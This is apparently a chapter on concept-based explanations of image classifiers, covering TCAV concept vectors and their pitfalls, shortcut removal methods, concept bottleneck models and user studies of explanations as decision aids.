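We can detect this with spatial norms. The spatial norm at each position in the grid is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries there. Suppose a layer has two positions with two channels each, and the vector's entries are (3, 4) on the left and (0, 1) on the right. The norms are 5 and 1, so the vector depends mainly on the left. Averaging the entries instead could hide this, because large positive and negative entries would cancel out.

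When the examples in Elements showed stripes on only one side, the norms on the other side were close to zero. When the stripes could appear anywhere, the norms averaged over many vectors were roughly even. But each individual vector had an uneven pattern that depended on its random negative examples, so the map should show the average.

Some position effects are harder to predict. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Averaging each channel over all positions before fitting the vector made this less common. It also raised the classifiers' average accuracy from 83% to 85%, and from 55% to 57% on images with replaced backgrounds. But averaging is a poor choice for a concept such as "dark corners", which is defined partly by position.

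We can also use this effect to test a model. Nicolson and colleagues added classes such as "striped triangles on the left" to Elements and computed separate vectors for stripes on the left and on the right. For this class, "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from random vectors, correctly showing that the network's response to stripes depended on their location. The same test could show whether a network that should recognise an object anywhere in the image favours one side. Vision transformers don't allow the same map of spatial norms. However, the left and right versions of a concept also gave different scores in a vision transformer, though the differences were smaller than in ResNet-50.

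### A melanoma classifier

All these problems came up when Nicolson and colleagues tried to explain a network that detects melanoma. They based the case on an earlier study whose data were not public, so they used similar public images. Their network, a ResNet-50, scored 0.91 at separating melanomas from other skin lesions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers tested 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled, including regular and irregular streaks. They also labelled three possible confounders themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. For each concept, they used 70 images and computed 30 vectors, each with different random negatives.

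| Concepts | Negative examples | Accuracy of the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Random images | 50–65% |
| Clinical | Images labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Confounders | Random images | 80–90% |

Some of the clinical vectors were no better than guessing when the negative examples were random images. It helped to use images labelled "absent" instead, such as lesions without streaks for the streaks vector.

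The TCAV scores looked convincing with either set of negatives. Many agreed across layers, and the irregular or atypical versions of the clinical signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The scores for confounders were often not significant. From these results alone, an analyst might have reported that the network uses clinical signs much as a doctor does and doesn't rely on confounders such as rulers.

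The cosines cast doubt on this. With the "absent" negatives, the vector for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels) had a cosine of 0.11 with the vector for irregular ones, and zero or less with every other concept. The two opposites were therefore the most similar, when we would expect them to be among the least. This is probably because both vectors were computed with the same negatives (lesions without visible vessels), so both partly represent "has visible vessels". The same thing happened with brown and black hair in the earlier example.

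A cosine of 0.11 is low, and two kinds of vessels do have something in common, so this doesn't prove that the vectors fail to capture regularity. But it means that a high score for "irregular vascular structures" might come from the vessels rather than their irregularity. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical vectors can give meaningful TCAV scores. A sensible next step would be to use irregular structures as the negatives for regular ones.

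The confounder vectors were more accurate, and their spatial norms were mostly plausible. In earlier layers, "dark corners" depended on the corners, while the clinical concepts depended on the centre, where the lesion is. But "dark borders" depended mainly on the top edge, so the researchers randomly flipped the example images and recomputed the confounder vectors. Accuracy improved and more layers gave significant scores, but the norms for "dark borders" were still lopsided.

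Even then, the scores supported only weak conclusions. The network seemed sensitive to dark corners, but the scores varied widely. Scores at one layer suggested that rulers raise the melanoma prediction, while scores at a later layer suggested that rulers lower it, although the vectors' accuracy differed by less than 1%. The later layer is also the last block of ResNet-50, which Nicolson and colleagues avoid in their other experiments because a single vector can only score 0 or 1 there. The TCAV scores therefore don't show whether the network uses rulers. Adding rulers to photographs of lesions and measuring the change in the prediction would be a better test.

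### Whether to keep using concept vectors

Nicolson and colleagues argue that concept vectors are still worth using but should be checked for these properties. Their results on Elements support this. When the training data contained no misleading association, the concepts that defined "striped triangles" scored high and the others did not. The properties can also be useful, since researchers can use similar vectors to find which concepts are associated in the data, and position-specific vectors to test how a network responds to location.

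The checks are worth doing because analysts often skip them. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed studies in medical imaging and computer vision that used concept vectors and found that almost none had examined these effects. The few exceptions had computed vectors in several layers.

But careful checking may leave very little to report. In the melanoma case, the checks prevented a false conclusion but did not answer the original question. Checks can also miss errors, because an analyst will only discover that "red" is entangled with "triangle" if they think to test triangles. People can deliberately manipulate concept explanations, so an auditor should choose the examples independently.

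The table lists the most common warning signs.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant concept scores high | Entanglement with a relevant concept | Compare examples that differ only in the concept, then change it in the input |
| Opposite concepts have similar vectors | Both sets of positives differ from the negatives in the same way | Use one concept as the negatives for the other |
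| A score rises as the concept becomes more common in one class of the test images | Entanglement with the class | Balance the concept across classes and repeat the analysis |
| Scores change direction between layers | The vectors represent different aspects of the concept, or some are poor | Report every layer and test each vector on classes with an obvious answer |
| Spatial norms are high in an unexpected place | The examples show the concept, or something that goes with it, in one place | Flip or shift the examples, or average over positions |
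| Scores look plausible but the vector's accuracy is near 50% | The vector barely represents the concept | Disregard the scores and try other examples or layers |
| Accuracy drops sharply on new backgrounds | The vector represents the concept's usual surroundings | Add negatives that show the surroundings without the concept |

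## Using concept explanations to correct models and support decisions

We can act on an explanation that passes these checks. After seeing the TCAV scores for the retina network, the doctor advising the team wanted to reduce the weight the network gave to one sign of disease. The vector used to find such a problem can also help correct it. Developers can also build a model whose answers depend on named concepts, so that a user can correct a concept and see the answer change. Evidence is mixed on whether people make better decisions as a result.

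### Removing a shortcut with a concept vector

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a copyright tag on photographs of horses. If we have a concept vector for the shortcut, we can make every input look the same along it. A method called P-ClArC does this by adding a step after the chosen layer:

a_new = a − ((a − z)·v)v

Here, a is the input's activations, v is the shortcut's vector scaled to length 1, and z is the average of the images without the shortcut.

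Suppose the vector for "tag" is (0.6, 0.8) and images without a tag have an average projection of 3 onto it. A tagged image at (4, 7) has a projection of 8, so the step moves it back 5 units along the vector, to (1, 3). The later layers can no longer use this direction to detect whether the image had a tag.

The step also moves images without a tag, which can destroy useful information. Suppose the shape of a horse adds 5 units along (1, 0). This raises the projection onto "tag" by 3, which the correction then removes. The horse's shape now contributes only (3.2, −2.4), so its signal along (1, 0) has shrunk by 36%. The method therefore works best when the shortcut's vector is nearly perpendicular to those of useful concepts. It also removes the concept for every class, even if it is a shortcut for one class and good evidence for another.

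A second method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the shortcut:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ(∇h·v)²

The term in brackets is the concept sensitivity from earlier. Squaring it penalises positive and negative values alike. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which the analyst can apply to only some classes. After this training, low sensitivity along v is no longer evidence that the network has stopped using the shortcut, because it may still use it along a direction that v misses. To check, we need to test the network on images where the shortcut points to the wrong class.

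*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared these two methods with three that don't use concept vectors:

- **Deep feature reweighting** retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images with and without the shortcut from each class.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups of images on which it does worst.
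- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation** edits each image until the network changes its answer. If a teacher sees that only the shortcut has changed, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

The researchers trained networks on five kinds of images, including portraits with a watermark and tissue slides from two hospitals. For four of these, they made two versions with different patterns of correlation, which gave nine datasets. They limited these versions to 1,000 images each. The rarest groups, such as smiling people with a faint watermark, had only eight images for training and two for choosing the settings.

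They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut and averaged the four results, so that common combinations didn't dominate. The table shows the mean of these averages over the nine datasets, and how often each method came first.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Datasets on which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 0 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 1 |
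| Group DRO | 71.3% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 2 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 6 |

Both methods that use concept vectors did better on average than the first two alternatives. P-ClArC improved accuracy on every dataset, while RR-ClArC usually improved it more but made no difference on one version of the tissue slides. Neither helped much with recognising blond hair when the shortcut was gender. On one version of that task, they raised accuracy from 72.7% to about 74.5%, compared with 79.1% for counterfactual knowledge distillation. Gender shows up in many features of a face, so a single vector may capture too little of it.

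The comparison isn't entirely even. Counterfactual knowledge distillation used a network trained on balanced data as its teacher in place of a human expert, who would have had to judge about 4,000 edited images for each dataset of 1,000. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because it reused training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly, so there was little to learn from them.

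The results in the table also assume that someone has labelled which images contain the shortcut. The researchers repeated the experiment with labels from a method that clusters heatmaps of the network's predictions, but they couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. With these labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on images of ovarian follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network. On a dataset of drawn squares, RR-ClArC's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the new labels were almost identical to the true ones. These swings probably occurred partly because the researchers chose the settings using only two images from each rare group. Collecting more of these images may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

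### Models that decide through concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder, g, scores an input between 0 and 1 on each named concept. The task predictor, f, computes the answer from these scores alone, usually with a linear formula, so the answer for an input x is f(g(x)). Researchers can train the two parts separately, one after the other, or together. They usually need examples labeled with both the concepts and the answer.

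Suppose a model distinguishes two species of sparrow by computing

3 × (striped chest) − 2 × (warm-coloured chest) − 1

and answers "Savannah sparrow" if the result is positive and "Le Conte's sparrow" if it is negative. For one photograph, the encoder gives "striped chest" a score of 0.1 and "warm-coloured chest" a score of 0.2. The result is −1.1, so the model answers "Le Conte's sparrow". A user who can see stripes on the bird's chest changes the first score to 1. The result rises to 1.6 and the answer becomes "Savannah sparrow".

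Changing a score in this way is called an intervention. Its effect is easy to predict because the sensitivity to each concept is its weight in the formula, which is the same for every photograph. But an intervention shows only what the model would output with different scores, not what it would output for a different photograph. A photograph of a bird with clearer stripes might change several scores at once.

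We can also add a bottleneck to a trained network. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, kept a trained encoder fixed and fitted one support vector machine per concept to its activations, the same procedure as finding concept vectors. They separately trained a logistic regression to predict the answer from the concepts, so here the answer depends on the support vector machines' outputs. The result is a new model, so its explanations needn't describe how the original network reached its answers.

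With CLIP, the classes don't have to be fixed in advance. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, added one layer that turns an image's embedding into concept scores and another that does the same for a text, such as a class name. To compare an image with a text, the model sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and adds up the largest products. It then scales the sum to allow for the overall size of the scores. A bird photograph and the word "flamingo" would match well if both scored high for "pink feathers" and "long legs". The model was on average 3.9 percentage points less accurate than CLIP after training on the target dataset, and 9.8 points less accurate on datasets it had not been trained on.

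### When scores carry more than the concept

In a bottleneck model, a score for "striped" should give the predictor information only about whether the input is striped. Researchers call it leakage when the score also carries other information about the answer.

Suppose we train the encoder and the predictor together to distinguish zebras from tigers. Both animals are striped, but the encoder learns to give zebras a "striped" score of 0.9 and tigers 0.8. The predictor can then compute 100 × (striped − 0.85) and predict "zebra" whenever the result is positive. Its predictions are always correct, although the explanation for both animals is "striped".

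Leakage can also make correct interventions harmful. A user looking at a tiger might reasonably raise its score for "striped" from 0.8 to 1, since the stripes are obvious. The result would rise from −5 to 15, and the answer would incorrectly change to "zebra".

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but information can also leak through which concepts score high. Shi and colleagues label their training images with an object detector that looks only for the concepts listed for each image's class. An encoder trained on these labels could recognise the class first and then give high scores to that class's concepts, whether or not they are visible. The bottleneck model that still worked with random words as concept names had the same weakness.

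High accuracy is also weak evidence that the scores match their names. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear predictor can do well even with randomly chosen concept vectors if there are enough of them. For example, suppose the network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the logit to be predicted is 3a₁ + a₂. We choose two arbitrary directions and name the resulting scores "wings" (c₁ = a₁ + a₂) and "beak" (c₂ = a₁ − a₂). The predictor can recover the logit exactly as 2c₁ + c₂, although neither score has anything to do with wings or beaks.

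One remedy is to limit how many concepts an answer can use, since a few random scores carry much less information than hundreds. With a limit of five, Shi and colleagues' model averaged 71.1% accuracy on four benchmarks, 2.5 points more than the best earlier bottleneck model they tested. A limit makes leakage harder but doesn't rule it out, as the zebra example shows with only one concept. Checking the scores against images that people have labelled is therefore still worthwhile, as is testing whether correcting a wrong score tends to correct the answer.

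### Splitting a logit exactly

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built a model that finds its own concepts and computes its answers from them. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier, so the later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Any information missing from the reconstruction is also missing from the explanation, but it can't affect the answer as it could in an ordinary network.

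The rest of the network consists of B-cos layers. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a nonlinear function. A B-cos layer has no added constants, and its output is W(x)x, where the weights W(x) depend on the input x. For any one input, a chain of such layers is equivalent to a single table of weights, which we get by multiplying the tables of the separate layers. We can therefore write the logit as a sum:

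logit = w₁(u)u₁ + w₂(u)u₂ + …

Here uᵢ is the amount of concept i in the image, and wᵢ(u) is the concept's weight for that image. Each term is one concept's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit. (In the full model, each concept has a term for every position in the image, and its contribution is the sum of those terms.) For one photograph of a school bus, a concept that seems to represent the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

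Even when concept contributions sum exactly to the logit, they don't measure what would happen if we removed a concept, because the weights would change too. Suppose the logit is (u₁ + u₂)². For an image with concept amounts of 3 and 1, the logit is 16 and both weights are 4, so the contributions are 12 and 4. Removing the second concept would lower the logit to 9, a drop of 7, though its contribution was only 4.

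The contributions are still useful for ranking concepts. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of contribution, the logit fell faster than when they ordered them by gradients or by the Sobol index that CRAFT uses. At an early layer, removing a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy. These concepts were active for every image and may represent little more than the average activations. Ranking by contribution still worked best when the researchers excluded them.

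FaCT also helps to explain mistakes, because all classes share the same concepts. When the network labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", concepts that looked like a ball, sports jerseys and bare limbs contributed to the logits for both sports. A method that finds separate concepts for each class might list a ball under both without showing that the network represents the two balls as the same concept.

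On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, FaCT's accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of the same B-cos network without the autoencoder. This difference excludes any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers. FaCT took 4 to 8% longer to run. A more serious limitation is that it can't explain an existing ordinary network. Its concepts also need names, and a name such as "yellow" can be wrong even if the concept's contribution is exact.

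### Liking an explanation and understanding the model

People can like an explanation without understanding the model any better, and understanding the model doesn't always help them make better decisions. Studies measure liking by collecting ratings or preferences, understanding by asking people what a model relies on or what it will answer, and decisions by counting how often people get the task itself right.

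Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured only the first of these. They showed 38 volunteers the images that most strongly activated each concept and asked them to rate how interpretable the concept was from 1 to 5. FaCT's concepts scored much higher than the single channels of a B-cos network. But a high rating shows only that people saw a pattern in the images, and they may have been wrong about what the network responds to.

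The experiment with captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers also tested how well people understood saliency maps. Each of the 50 participants saw maps for one of two networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and the other with fully random ones. They did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. As mentioned earlier, they were right only 52% of the time. Whenever one kind of map gave the right impression, the other did not. Nobody saw TCAV scores, so the study is evidence against saliency maps but doesn't show that people understand concept explanations.

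*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* describes a direct test with 125 people. Each person saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or saw ten example images for each class instead. Those given concepts ticked the ones they could see in each of ten photographs. The software used their ticks to compute a score for each of four scene classes, and they then chose the class they thought the network had predicted.

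| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in a photograph that people ticked. For the concept groups, the researchers scored each class from a person's ticks and counted the prediction as correct if the highest-scoring class was the network's answer. This measures how well people could apply the explanation rather than how well they could guess the answer themselves. The researchers used only photographs where ticking every concept correctly would give the right class, so the errors came from missed or wrongly ticked concepts.

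The advantage over example images was small, at 64.8% versus 60.0%. If the groups were about the same size, the standard error of this difference is about 7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

After seeing how often explanations of each length matched the network's predictions, the same people chose how many concepts they would like an explanation to have. Eight, 16 and 32 were the most popular choices, with 82% of the votes between them, while 6% chose 64. Going from 8 to 32 concepts made people slower and worse at recognising concepts, but 21% still preferred 32.

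Other studies of whether explanations help people understand a model had better results. In Schrouff and colleagues' study, people who saw both global and local explanations predicted the network's answers more accurately than those who saw none. CRAFT's explanations helped in two of the three tests Fel and colleagues ran. Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on the task and on how much the reader has to work out.

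### Deciding with a model's help

Early tests of concept bottleneck models used a program to replace wrong concept scores with correct ones, which made the models' answers more accurate. People may change different concepts than a program would, or make mistakes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) therefore tested interventions with people in two studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

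In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs of skin lesions. All of them could see and change the concept scores, and half also saw saliency maps. They were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model. But the study had no group working without the model, so the doctors might have done as well alone.

Seven of the 12 doctors changed at least one concept score, and their accuracy was almost the same as that of the others (78.6% against 78.0%). The changes usually made the scores more accurate, but only 14 of the 93 altered the model's diagnosis, which suggests that the doctors paid attention to concepts that had little weight in the model.

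The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis for 66% of the images on which they changed a concept, compared with 82% of the other images. Furby and colleagues suggest that interventions helped the doctors trust the model about as much as its 70% accuracy deserved. Another explanation is that the doctors were more likely to change concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

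The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who each played 15 games of blackjack. After the first game, a model recommended moves. Half the participants had an accurate model and half a less accurate one. Within each half, some people saw only the recommendation, some also saw the concepts (such as the total value of the player's cards), and others saw concepts that they could change, with or without saliency maps.

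With the accurate model, people who saw concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the recommendation. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference had a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. People who changed concepts did not choose significantly better moves than those who didn't.

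Changing concepts brought people and the model into closer agreement. When people intervened on a move, they agreed with 77% of the model's original recommendations and 83% of its final ones. They may have learned something from the model, but they may also have changed the concepts until it recommended the move they wanted.

Both studies also asked people how well the explanations helped them understand the model. The doctors' average score was 0.68 out of 1, which is typical for this questionnaire. With the accurate blackjack model, people who saw concepts gave an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for those who saw no explanation, so the concepts made little difference to the ratings.

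### Two larger studies of decisions

Bogani and colleagues tested bottleneck models as decision aids with many more people. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 participants distinguished Savannah from Le Conte's sparrows, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each model had six concepts. The researchers expected participants to be familiar with emails but to find the email concepts open to interpretation. They expected the birds to be unfamiliar, with concepts that were easy to see.

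The researchers randomly assigned people to receive no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts they could change. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct. The table shows how often people were right.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
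| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from each other. For sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without help, while the group that saw only the answer did not. The differences between the concept groups and the answer-only group were not significant, so the result doesn't show that concepts were better than the answer alone. The best groups were only about three percentage points more accurate than the model alone, which was right 80% of the time.

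Concepts may help people notice when a model is wrong. On emails the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The p-value was 0.047 after correction for multiple tests, so this result needs repeating. The sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind between the full groups.

People generally used interventions as intended. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. In the email study, they changed 22% and 9%, perhaps because it is harder to judge whether an email creates time pressure than whether a bird has a striped chest. Changing a concept was associated with better decisions only in the sparrow study, where people were right 88% of the time when they changed something and 79% when they didn't.

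About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. The people who remained may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding the same kind of people made no difference for emails. Their argument is only partly convincing, since care may help more when the answer is visible in a photograph. Comparing the full groups is fairer because people were assigned to them at random, and that difference, 83% against 79%, was not significant.

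Bogani and colleagues also measured confidence and trust. In the sparrow study, participants who could change concepts were more confident than those without help, but there was no such difference in the email study. Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the kinds of help in either study. However, people who actually changed concepts agreed less with one statement, that the system could do better than a novice. Seeing the model's mistakes may have made them more sceptical, which is reasonable because the model is wrong about one item in five.

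The conditions favoured the bottleneck model. The researchers chose sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked their labels by hand. They also used few concepts, whereas a model for many classes would usually need more. They expect such models to help most when people are unsure of the answer, can easily recognise the concepts and are willing to change them. Tests of these models should involve the people who will rely on them and include a group that sees only the answer, because in both studies the answer alone gave most of the improvement over no help.
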